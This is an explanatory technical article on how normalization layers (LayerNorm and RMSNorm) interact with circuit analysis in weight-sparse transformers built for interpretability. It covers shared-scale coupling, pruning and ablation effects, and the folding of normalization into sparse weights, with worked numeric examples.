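# Keeping, freezing or removing normalization layers in weight-sparse transformers built for interpretability

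## Weight-sparse transformers and their normalization layers

A weight-sparse transformer is a language model trained so that nearly all of its weights are exactly zero. Researchers build such models for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes from its weights and activations. In an ordinary, dense transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons take part in many unrelated behaviors. With most of the connections gone, the part of the network that produces one behavior, called a circuit, can be small enough to draw on a page. Weight-sparse transformers still have the normalization layers of dense ones, which rescale a token's whole vector by a single number computed from that vector. These layers help training, but they also make parts of the network depend on each other even where no weight connects them. Anyone who trains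 a weight-sparse model to read its circuits therefore has to decide whether to keep, freeze or remove its normalization layers.

### The residual stream and its readers

A transformer represents text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token from input to output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Each layer reads the stream through a linear projection, performs a computation, and adds the result back through another linear projection. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. An unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. The coordinates of the stream are its channels.

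Attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers alternate along the stream. Attention layers move information between tokens through heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, averages their values, weighted by how well each key matches the query, and writes the average to the current token's stream. MLP layers process each token separately. One matrix feeds a set of neurons, each neuron applies a nonlinear function, and a second matrix writes the results back to the stream.

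Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their dense toy models because it can be merged into the adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling". That was a reasonable simplification for those models, but it omits the variable scaling, which is the main issue in a sparse model.

The original transformer normalized the residual stream itself, after each addition. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, analyzed the alternative known as pre-norm, which *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes as a prevalent choice today. A pre-norm block updates the stream $x$ in two steps, and one more normalization comes before the output:

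$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$
$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$
$$\mathrm{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)$$

A pre-norm model with eight blocks has sixteen internal normalization layers, two per block, and one final normalization. Xiong and colleagues showed that the older post-norm placement produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, which is why it needs a slow learning-rate warm-up, whereas pre-norm gradients are well behaved. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) explains that the final normalization is there because the residual stream usually has a high variance once every block has added its output. Because pre-norm normalizes only the copy of the stream that each layer reads, the stream itself remains a plain sum, which matters for reading circuits.

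### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two formulas are in common use. For a token vector $x$ with $d$ channels, LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta_i, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_j-\mu)^2}$$

where the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned, one of each per channel. RMSNorm drops the mean and, as transformers generally use it, the bias:

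$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}$$

Implementations usually add a tiny constant under the root to avoid division by zero. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm because the earlier batch normalization computes its statistics over a whole batch of training examples, so it depends on the batch size and is hard to apply to recurrent networks. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced RMSNorm as a substitute that requires less computation, arguing that LayerNorm works because of the rescaling, not the centering. They measured comparable performance with running times 7% to 64% shorter.

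Suppose a token's vector has four channels, (2, 4, 4, 8), with every gain set to 1 and every bias to 0. The mean of the squares is 25, so the root mean square is 5, and RMSNorm returns (0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1.6). LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of 4.5, then divides by the standard deviation of about 2.18, which gives roughly (−1.15, −0.23, −0.23, 1.61). Both methods divide every channel by the same number, the normalization scale, which differs from token to token.

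The scale is also the only part of either formula that resists simplification. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that the centering, the gain and the bias can all move into neighboring layers. Take the gain. If $W$ is the matrix that reads the normalized vector and $s$ is the scale, then

$$W\left(\gamma \odot \frac{x}{s}\right) = \frac{(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma))\,x}{s}$$

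so multiplying each column of $W$ by its channel's gain, once, makes the gain disappear as a separate step. This is called folding. The division by $s$ stays behind, because $s$ depends on $x$ and no fixed matrix can reproduce it.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

Most work on this subject relies on models that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They started from an architecture close to GPT-2, replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm, and trained on Python code. Most of their experiments use models with eight blocks and a residual stream of 2,048 channels.

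At each training step, the AdamW optimizer first updates the weights as usual. Magnitude masking then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero, so that every matrix has the same fraction of nonzero entries. Biases and token embeddings are masked in the same way. Gradients and the optimizer's running averages stay dense, so a weight at zero still receives updates and can become nonzero again at a later step.

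The number of nonzero weights, written L0, starts at the full count and falls linearly over the first half of training (over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models). In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Gao and colleagues also impose a milder limit on activations. At each place where a layer reads, computes or writes, a function keeps the quarter of the values that are largest in magnitude and zeroes the rest. This makes what layers read from and add to the residual stream sparse, but not the stream itself. The model also includes a dense table of bigram scores, added directly to the logits so that the sparse weights need not encode which token tends to follow which. Training these models without divergence requires further measures, including gradient clipping.

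The word "sparse" also covers other designs. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer model with dense weights in which only a handful of MLP neurons fire on any token. The model also uses RMSNorm. Sparse activations limit how many neurons are active at once, while sparse weights limit which neurons can influence which others. A later essay from the OpenAI project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, presents the main attraction of sparse weights as being a straightforward way to ensure that interactions are sparse. This holds only for interactions that pass through weights, and a normalization scale is not a weight, so magnitude masking does not affect it.

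Gao and colleagues estimate that training and using a weight-sparse transformer takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of comparable capability. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes it as hard to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Evidence about normalization in weight-sparse transformers therefore comes from a few small models.

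### Nodes, edges and the size of a circuit

Gao and colleagues define nodes and edges as the units for measuring how simple a circuit is. A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head's query, key or value, a residual channel as a layer reads it, or a residual channel as a layer writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit, one neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges. The read nodes sit immediately after RMSNorm, and the write nodes sit just before the addition to the residual stream. Anything one layer writes therefore passes through a normalization layer before another layer reads it, but the division there counts as neither a node nor an edge.

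Pruning finds the circuit for a given task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python, for example whether a variable defined earlier is a set or a string. They freeze the model's weights, give every node an on-off switch, and train the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. Nodes that are off undergo mean ablation, which fixes their activation at its average over the training data for every token. Zero ablation, which some later work prefers, sets the activation to zero. The goal is the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 on the right answer. Circuit size is the number of remaining edges, averaged over the tasks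 with a geometric mean.

By this measure, circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss, and the gap held across the range of task losses Gao and colleagues tried. In the reverse test, deleting only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task. Lowering L0 in a model of fixed size made circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text, while widening the model at a fixed L0 made circuits smaller and improved prediction.

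Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of the three tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori also doubts that pruned circuits always match what the full model does. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* provides a different kind of support. Its automated pipeline found a short, verifiable description for 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones.

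It seems to matter that the weights are sparse during training. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined vision transformers that were trained dense and then pruned until 70% or 90% of their weights were zero. At matched fidelity, their circuits were no smaller than those of the dense original, and in four of the pruned models they were slightly larger. These were image models with much milder sparsity, so the result does not contradict the 16-fold figure, but it is a reason not to expect sparse weights alone to produce small circuits.

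One circuit that Gao and colleagues traced by hand closes Python strings, which must end with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened them. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

1. The embeddings of the two opening-quote tokens mark the stream in two residual channels, one for each type of quote.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer convert these marks into two other channels. One is positive after either type of quote and serves as a quote detector. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
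3. Much later, in layer 10, one attention head uses the detector channel as its key and the type channel as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote, wherever it stands, and copies its type.
4. The head writes the copied type to a residual channel at the last token, and that channel raises the logit of the matching closing quote.

The two neurons and the head's query-key and value channels have a total of 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The published diagram shows every one of them. Gao and colleagues also draw boxes marked "rmsnorm" at the inputs to the MLP layer and the attention head. Each box divides by a number computed from all the channels of the token's vector, not only the few in the circuit.

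### Four ways to treat a normalization layer

The simplest option is to keep normalization live, meaning that the layer computes its scale from each input vector in both the full and the pruned model. The standard pruning procedure does this.

A second option is to change the analysis and leave the model as it is. Drori ran the unpruned model on each batch of text, saved the scale of every normalization layer at every token, and patched these frozen scales into the pruned model as it processed the same text. Baroni and colleagues note that researchers studying dense models often do something similar, treating the scale as a constant to make their calculations linear.

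One can also train a transformer without normalization from the first step. Baroni and colleagues cite toy language models that Nabeshima trained this way in 2024, but expect the approach to work only at small scale. They also mention Dynamic Tanh, which replaces normalization with the function $\tanh(\alpha x)$, applied to each channel separately. This removes the scale that normalization computes across channels, but the function is still nonlinear.

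Finally, one can train with normalization and remove it afterwards. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for the smallest GPT-2 model, and Baroni and colleagues extended it to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Their procedure replaces the scale that one layer computes for each token with a constant, the average scale over a batch of tokens. It then trains the model a little further so that it adapts, and moves on to the next layer. Replacing all the layers at once damages the model irreparably. A layer with a constant scale is a fixed-scale normalization, which is linear apart from its bias, so it can be folded into the neighboring weights and removed.

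Frozen scales and fixed-scale normalization are easy to confuse, partly because the terms overlap. Baroni and colleagues, for example, write of freezing the scaling factor when they remove normalization. To see the difference, suppose that an RMSNorm layer receives the vector (2, 4, 4, 8), and that pruning with zero ablation then deletes whatever wrote to the fourth channel, so the layer now receives (2, 4, 4, 0). Suppose also that a fixed-scale version of the layer uses the constant 4.

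| Treatment | Divisor for this token | Output after pruning | Divisor for other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 3, from the pruned vector | (0.67, 1.33, 1.33, 0) | computed afresh |
| Frozen scale | 5, saved from the unpruned run | (0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 0) | each token's own saved value |
| Fixed scale | 4, a constant | (0.5, 1, 1, 0) | 4 |

Under live normalization, deleting the fourth channel inflates the other three. Freezing the scale and using a fixed one both prevent this, so they look alike. But the frozen value is 5 only because the fourth channel held an 8 before it was deleted, so it still carries information from the pruned part of the model. Getting it requires first running the full model on the same text, and because it differs from token to token, it cannot be folded into a weight matrix. With no nodes deleted, however, dividing by the saved scales reproduces the intact model's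 output exactly. A fixed scale needs no separate run of the full model and carries no information about the current token. It changes what the intact model computes, here from (0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1.6) to (0.5, 1, 1, 2), and the further training is meant to repair that damage.

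## How one shared scale links every part of a circuit

Under live normalization, deleting one channel of the vector (2, 4, 4, 8) inflated the other three, although no weight ran between them. The size of that effect follows from the formula for RMSNorm. With the gain folded away and the tiny constant under the root left out, write $r$ for the scale:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2}$$

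A small change in channel $j$ always changes the denominator, at the rate $x_j/(d\,r)$. If $i$ and $j$ are the same channel, it changes the numerator as well. The quotient rule puts the two effects together:

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{r} - \frac{x_i x_j}{d\,r^3}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025), a paper on generative models, derives the same expression in order to bound how sharply RMSNorm can respond to its input.

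The first term is ordinary division. It links each output to its own input, so a diagram with one line per channel shows it correctly. The second term is nonzero for every pair of active channels, whether or not a weight connects them. Increasing any channel's magnitude moves all the other outputs toward zero.

The second term is simpler in relative terms. Let $p_j = x_j^2 / \sum_k x_k^2$ be channel $j$'s share of the sum of squares. If $x_j$ grows by 1%, every other output shrinks by the same proportion, about $p_j$ times 1%. One number per sending channel therefore describes the links between all pairs of channels.

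*Transforming Rank* (2026), a study of how signals change with depth, writes the whole table of derivatives as a scaled projection, $\frac{1}{r}(I - \hat{x}\hat{x}^\top)$, where $\hat{x}$ is the token's vector scaled to length 1. The term in brackets removes the part of any change that points along the vector's current direction. So if a layer adds a small vector that only lengthens the residual stream, the next layer to read the stream receives almost the same input as it would have without that addition. The normalized stream that each layer reads is therefore not a sum of independent contributions.

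### A worked example with four channels

For the vector (3, 1, 1, 1), the squares add up to 12 and their mean is 3, so $r$ is 1.73 and the second output is 0.58. If the first channel is set to zero, the mean of the squares falls to 0.75, $r$ falls to 0.87, and the second output doubles to 1.15. A neuron that reads only the second channel then receives twice the input, even though that channel still holds a 1, the neuron's one incoming edge is unchanged, and no edge connects the two channels.

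The derivative alone would have underestimated this. At the starting point the second output changes by −0.144 for each unit of the first channel, so removing all 3 units ought to raise it by 0.43, to 1.01. The shortfall arises because derivatives describe small changes and an ablation is a large one. For deletions there is an exact rule: setting channel $j$ to zero multiplies every other output by

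$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_j}}$$

The first channel held 9 of the 12 units in the sum of squares, so $p_j$ is 0.75 and the factor is 2.

A dominant channel's output also responds weakly to changes in that channel. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first channel is only 0.144, because increasing the channel also increases the denominator. It would be 0.58 if the denominator stayed fixed at 1.73.

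### Width and dominant channels

Using only four channels exaggerates the problem. Most of the models that Gao and colleagues trained have 2,048 channels, and in a stream that wide, the same rule gives very different results depending on what an ablation removes.

| Channels set to zero, out of 2,048 | Share of the sum of squares | Factor on every remaining output |
|---|---|---|
| One, when all are equally large | 0.05% | 1.0002 |
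| One that is 10 times as large as the rest | 4.7% | 1.02 |
| One that is 45 times as large as the rest | 50% | 1.41 |
| Half of them, when all are equally large | 50% | 1.41 |
| All but 20, when all are equally large | 99% | 10.1 |

Deleting one ordinary channel in a wide model changes the scale too little to matter. Deleting a channel much larger than the others changes it a lot, and so does deleting many small channels together. Pruning deletes many channels together, since it searches for a circuit by switching off nearly everything else. The factors in the table are for zero ablation; mean ablation will usually change the scale less.

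Weight sparsity probably makes dominant channels more common. Gao and colleagues found that the kurtosis of the final residual stream, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest, rises as L0 falls and as the total number of parameters grows. If kurtosis is computed across a token's $d$ channels as the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean square, then $d$ divided by the kurtosis is the number of equally large channels, with the rest at zero, that would give the same kurtosis. For a stream of 2,048 normally distributed values, which has a kurtosis of about 3, that number is about 680. At a kurtosis of 50 it would be 41. This evidence is indirect because kurtosis measures how unequal the channels are, not how much the scale changes when a particular node is removed.

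Direct measurements exist for dense models. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied why deleting an attention head often damages a prediction less than the head's contribution would suggest. One reason turned out to be the normalization layer before the output. If $S$ is its scale before the ablation and $S'$ the scale afterwards, and no other component responds, the logit of the correct token changes by

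$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in what the head itself adds to that logit. Suppose the logit is 15, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The second part of the formula takes away 0.51, but the first part gives back 0.30, because the smaller scale amplifies everything that remains. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5.

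In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, Rushing and Nanda ablated one such head over a million tokens and examined the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The scale decreased on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, on 99% with mean ablation and on 100% with zero ablation. Their explanation is that a head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had supported it. Only normalization could respond to the change in that model. Averaged over many layers and several models, the change in scale made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as indicative only. They note that the mechanism works the same way under RMSNorm.

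### What the edge count leaves out

Circuit diagrams of dense models such as GPT-2 are understood to be incomplete, so leaving out an effect of this kind is one approximation among many. The edge count of a weight-sparse circuit, however, is meant to cover every interaction between its nodes, and the caption of the quote-closing circuit reads "We omit no detail". Normalization adds interactions that the edge count does not include. In a model with 2,048 channels, a layer that reads two of them has 4,094 cross-channel derivatives, all of them nonzero if every channel is active. Baroni and colleagues write that, in transformers generally, the scale causes each component to affect almost every component downstream.

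In these models, the function that keeps only the largest quarter of the values at each node location also links channels, since deleting a large value can let a smaller one through. But this function only affects which values are kept, while the normalization scale changes the size of all of them.

Pruning masks a read node after the division, so switching one off does not change the scale $r$. Switching off a write node changes the residual stream at that token, and with it the scale of every later normalization layer that reads the token. Switching off a neuron or attention channel has the same effect by changing what is written to the stream. A circuit can therefore depend on nodes outside its diagram being switched off. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori found that pruning took advantage of this.

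How much harm follows depends on how the circuit encodes its information. The quote-closing circuit marks the type of quote by the sign of a channel, and since $r$ is always positive, no change of scale can turn a double quote into a single one. It could still alter how strongly the head attends or how far the final logit moves. Another circuit that Gao and colleagues traced is more exposed. It decides whether a nested Python list needs one closing bracket or two:

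1. A value channel in layer 2 detects open brackets, and an attention head averages it over the preceding text.
2. The head writes the average to one residual channel, whose size stands for the depth of nesting.
3. A head in layer 4 reads that size as its query and compares it with a learned threshold, so that it responds only inside nested lists.

The published sketch of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, with a normalization step before each attention head. The layer-4 head reads the depth only after it is divided by the scale $r$, so a larger $r$ makes a nested list look shallower, whatever caused the increase. Gao and colleagues showed that the size of the value in the depth channel matters by making the list very long, which diluted the average and led the full model to close nested lists with a single bracket. Averaging caused that failure, not normalization, but a change in $r$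 would also move the depth value relative to the same threshold.

The omission also affects readings of single weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) call the zero weights trivially interpretable because they contribute nothing to the model's behavior. This is true of the weights, but the two channels that a zero weight might have connected are not necessarily independent. For the nonzero weights, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one weight at a time to zero, record which predictions change, and have a language model describe the contexts of those changes. Ablation measures a weight's total effect, including any part that reaches the output through a scale. The resulting description can therefore be right about when a weight matters even where the edges do not show how it affects the output.

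### Drawing the scale as one multiplication

The shared scale matters less if it hardly varies, because a normalization layer then amounts to multiplying by a constant, and one symbol in the diagram is enough. The "rmsnorm" boxes in the quote-closing diagram represent normalization roughly this way. Heimersheim cites earlier observations that in GPT-2 the standard deviation of the residual stream varies little between forward passes, except at the first token and end-of-text tokens. Gao and colleagues also use an average scale in one experiment, where they transfer an edit from a sparse model to a dense one and correct for the difference in scale with a single ratio averaged over a reference dataset.

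The reply is even stronger for a single run. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which analyzes a transformer trained on the board game Othello, treats the standard deviation at each token as a fixed number. This lets researchers trace each earlier component's contribution through LayerNorm separately without changing the computed result.

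Treating the scale as constant drops the second term of the derivative. *Transforming Rank* isolates this term with a variant of RMSNorm that performs the same division but blocks gradients from flowing through the scale. The outputs are identical, but the derivative becomes $1/r$ for a channel's own input and zero for all others. A constant scale therefore reproduces the layer's output exactly on the original input but can give the wrong output when part of that input is removed. If the first channel of (3, 1, 1, 1) is set to zero, a constant scale still gives 0.58 for the second output, while the real layer returns 1.15. Researchers use circuit diagrams mostly to work out what would happen if a part were missing. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that constant-scale estimates of the effect of removing an attention head were off by about half the size of the effect on average.

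Even small variation in the scales can matter, since GPT-2 breaks when constants replace all of them at once. However, the model recovers quickly when normalization is removed gradually, and Heimersheim takes this as a sign that treating normalization as linear probably hides no important behavior. That seems reasonable for GPT-2, but the scales of a heavily pruned sparse model may not stay close to their usual values.

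Whether the coupling matters in a given case is something one can check. *Readout is not Recovery* (2026) had found that different channels of a vision-language model matter for emitting image coordinates and for repairing the effects of a corrupted image, and it tested whether the shared denominator of the final RMSNorm had produced the difference. The test carries a direction $g$ from the output side of the layer back to the input side:

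$$g_{\text{pre}} = \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \frac{y\,(y \cdot g)}{d}\right)$$

This takes one dot product per token, without computing the full $d \times d$ table of derivatives. In that case, the difference already existed before normalization, so the coupling was real but did not explain the result.

### Computing with the scale

Toy models show that a network can also use the shared scale to compute. *Re-examining LayerNorm*, a 2022 post by Winsor, then at the company Conjecture, treats normalization as an activation function and describes two operations that it makes possible.

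A normalization layer can turn a continuous quantity into something close to its sign. Suppose an input $x$ is multiplied by 5 and placed next to a channel that always holds 1, and the layer scales the pair to length 1. The first output is $5x/\sqrt{25x^2+1}$, which is 0.71 for an input of 0.2, 0.98 for an input of 1, and almost exactly 1 for an input of 10. Negative inputs give the same values with a minus sign. In a circuit diagram, this would appear as one weight and one constant, with no neuron.

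The other operation is folding, which needs only a shift before normalization. If we add 2 to the first coordinate of points on a circle of radius 1 and then normalize, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both end up with a first coordinate of 1, while (0, 1) ends up at 0.89. Both extremes now have a higher value than the middle, so folding acts as a rough absolute value. Winsor trained networks three units wide, with normalization as their only nonlinearity, and they learned to separate two interlocking spirals.

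In *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024), Ni, Guo and colleagues proved more generally that a network made only of linear layers and LayerNorm, with three neurons per layer, can assign any labels to $m$ samples if the number of LayerNorm layers grows in proportion to $m$. The result also holds for RMSNorm, because LayerNorm without its gain and bias is RMSNorm applied to a centered vector, and the preceding linear layer can do the centering.

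These results show what normalization can do, but they don't show whether trained language models use it that way. The evidence from larger models is mostly about the final normalization, where some of GPT-2's neurons appear to adjust the model's confidence by changing the scale. Weight-sparse training might encourage such uses because it limits the number of nonzero weights but not the use of the scale, though this is conjecture. If a sparse model did compute something through the scale, its circuit would look simpler than the actual computation.

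## Choosing between RMSNorm and LayerNorm in a sparse model

Switching from LayerNorm to RMSNorm removes the mean subtraction and the learned bias, but every channel is still divided by a scale computed from all of them. The two removed steps matter more in a weight-sparse model than in a dense one because both can turn zeros into nonzero values. Gao and colleagues chose RMSNorm because it gives zero a "privileged meaning" in the residual stream and because its learned gain can be folded into the next weight matrix without changing L0. They report no comparison run with LayerNorm, so the argument for RMSNorm is mainly algebraic.

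### What happens to a channel at zero

Suppose a token's vector is (8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), with only the first of its eight channels in use. The root mean square is 2.83, so RMSNorm returns 2.83 in the first channel and 0 in the other seven. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 1 and divides by the standard deviation of 2.65, which gives 2.65 in the first channel and −0.38 in each of the others. A neuron that reads one of the empty channels then receives an input, although no layer has written to that channel. This input equals $-\mu/\sigma$, which differs from token to token, so a fixed bias cannot cancel it.

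The derivatives show the same difference. With $y$ for the output before gain and bias, LayerNorm's has the same form as RMSNorm's, with $\sigma$ in place of $r$ and an extra $1/d$:

$$ \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{d} - \frac{y_i y_j}{d}\right)$$

Under RMSNorm, a channel at exactly zero has $y = 0$, so a small change in it does not affect the other channels, and it stays at zero when they change slightly. The extra $1/d$ term in LayerNorm links every pair of channels, including those at zero. With 2,048 channels each link is weak, but the effects add up when pruning deletes many channels whose values have the same sign.

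Activation sparsity makes the shift more awkward. After each internal normalization layer, Gao and colleagues keep only the quarter of the channels with the largest magnitudes, which is two of the eight here. Under RMSNorm, the second channel kept is zero, so keeping it changes nothing. LayerNorm shifts the empty channels to −0.38, so one of them is kept and passes a nonzero value to the next layer.

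However, Gao and colleagues note that the residual stream of these models is rarely exactly zero. In practice, the benefit of RMSNorm concerns values near zero, which RMSNorm only rescales but LayerNorm also shifts.

### Folding normalization into sparse weights

Folding the gain $\gamma_i$ into a neuron's incoming weight $w_i$ from channel $i$ replaces $w_i$ with $\gamma_i w_i$. For example, incoming weights (2, 0, 0, −1) and gains (0.5, 3, 1, 2) give folded weights (1, 0, 0, −2). Zero weights stay zero whatever the gains are, so L0 does not rise. Gao and colleagues store these matrices with one row per residual channel, so each gain rescales one row (a column in the notation of the earlier folding formula).

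Subtracting the mean is also a linear operation, so it can fold into the same weights:

$$\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - \mu) = \sum_i (w_i - \bar{w})\,x_i, \qquad \bar{w} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i w_i$$

Folding LayerNorm's centering step into a neuron's incoming weights subtracts their average, $\bar{w}$, from each one, so a zero weight becomes $-\bar{w}$. Suppose a neuron reads 4 of 2,048 channels, with weights 0.5, 0.5, −0.25 and 0.25. This is the sparsest case Gao and colleagues allow, because their masking leaves every neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights to reduce the chance that it goes dead. The weights add up to 1, so $\bar{w}$ is 1/2,048, or about 0.0005. The four original weights barely change, but the other 2,044 become about −0.0005, and the neuron's L0 rises from 4 to 2,048. The zero weights stay at zero only if the neuron's weights add up to exactly zero, which ordinary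 training does not enforce.

Folding LayerNorm's mean subtraction into a sparse model's weights would make its neurons harder to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in one of Gao and colleagues' models that fires mostly on numeric tokens and has nine nonzero input weights. Their pipeline found a separate description for each weight, and these fall into groups such as single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. If that model had used LayerNorm, folding would have given the neuron a nonzero input weight for every residual channel. Nearly all of these weights would be tiny, and the pipeline cannot reliably describe weights whose removal hardly changes the loss.

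One can instead center everything that layers write to the residual stream. The stream's mean is then always zero, so LayerNorm's mean subtraction has no effect. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* does this for dense models. In a sparse model, it moves the problem from what a layer reads to what it writes. Centering subtracts the average of a neuron's outgoing weights from each of them, so a neuron that writes to 4 channels would have to write to all 2,048. The sparse token embeddings and output biases would become dense in the same way, and an empty channel would no longer hold a zero even before normalization.

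LayerNorm's bias $\beta$ does much less damage. It adds a constant, $\sum_i w_i \beta_i$, to the neuron's pre-activation, and this constant can be folded into the neuron's own bias. Folding it in can make a zero bias nonzero, and Gao and colleagues count biases toward sparsity too, but this adds at most one nonzero parameter per neuron and doesn't link channels.

| What is folded | Where it goes | Nonzero weights of a neuron that had 4 |
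|---|---|---|
| Gain | Incoming weights | 4 |
| Mean subtraction | Incoming weights | 2,048 |
| Mean subtraction | Outgoing weights, embeddings, output biases | 2,048 |
| LayerNorm bias | The neuron's bias | 4, and possibly one new bias |

The increase to 2,048 incoming weights per neuron somewhat overstates the added complexity, since all the new weights of a neuron have the same value. A diagram could show the mean as one extra node that reads every channel and connects to every neuron. For an MLP layer with 8,192 neurons and four incoming weights each, full folding raises the count from 32,768 weights to 16.8 million, whereas a mean node adds only 10,240 edges. However, the mean node would still depend on the whole residual stream, and sparse training is meant to prevent such dense connections.

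Activation sparsity also complicates folding RMSNorm's gain into the next weight matrix. A function between the gain and the matrix keeps only the largest quarter of the channels, so folding the gain can change which channels pass. Suppose the values after division are (0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1.6), the gains are (5, 1, 1, 1), and one channel in four may pass. The first channel passes with the gain in place, at 2.0, but the fourth passes if the gain is folded, at 1.6. L0 is the same either way, as Gao and colleagues say, but the folded model is equivalent only if the selection still ranks channels by their values after the gain. Training without a gain would avoid the issue. Folding mean subtraction into the incoming weights has the same problem, as does folding it into the outgoing weights, because another such selection comes between those weights and the residual stream.

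### How much the mean subtraction does in dense models

Dropping the subtraction would be a poor trade if models relied on it. Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, tested this by measuring angles. Subtracting the mean removes the part of a vector that points along the uniform vector (1, 1, …, 1). If $\theta$ is the angle between a token's vector and the uniform vector, then

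$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mu}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}$$

At 90 degrees the mean is zero, and LayerNorm without its bias gives the same result as RMSNorm.

Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven dense language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Five use LayerNorm, and the two Llama models use RMSNorm. In every model except GPT-2 XL, the vectors were at 90 degrees to the uniform vector on average, with little spread, even before normalization. To see whether training produces this pattern, they trained matched pairs of GPT-2-style models, one with LayerNorm and one with RMSNorm, at four sizes from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Both versions stayed at about 90 degrees at every checkpoint, so the GPT-2 architecture alone does not explain why GPT-2 XL differs.

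This result is not very surprising, since two random directions in a space with 2,048 dimensions are typically within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle. Gupta and colleagues also compared the hidden vectors with two randomly chosen vectors and found the same average angle of 90 degrees. The uniform vector seems to be an arbitrary direction with no special role in these models, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm's mean subtraction is redundant.

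None of these models is weight-sparse, and sparsity could change the result. If $k$ of $d$ channels hold the same positive value and the rest hold zero, the angle $\theta$ between the activation vector and the all-ones vector satisfies $\cos\theta = \sqrt{k/d}$. With 20 active channels out of 2,048, the angle is 84 degrees and LayerNorm maps a zero channel to −0.10. With 200 active channels, the angle is 72 degrees and a zero channel becomes −0.33. Mixed signs bring the angle back toward 90 degrees, so the effect depends on whether the active channels in a sparse model mostly share a sign, which nobody seems to have measured.

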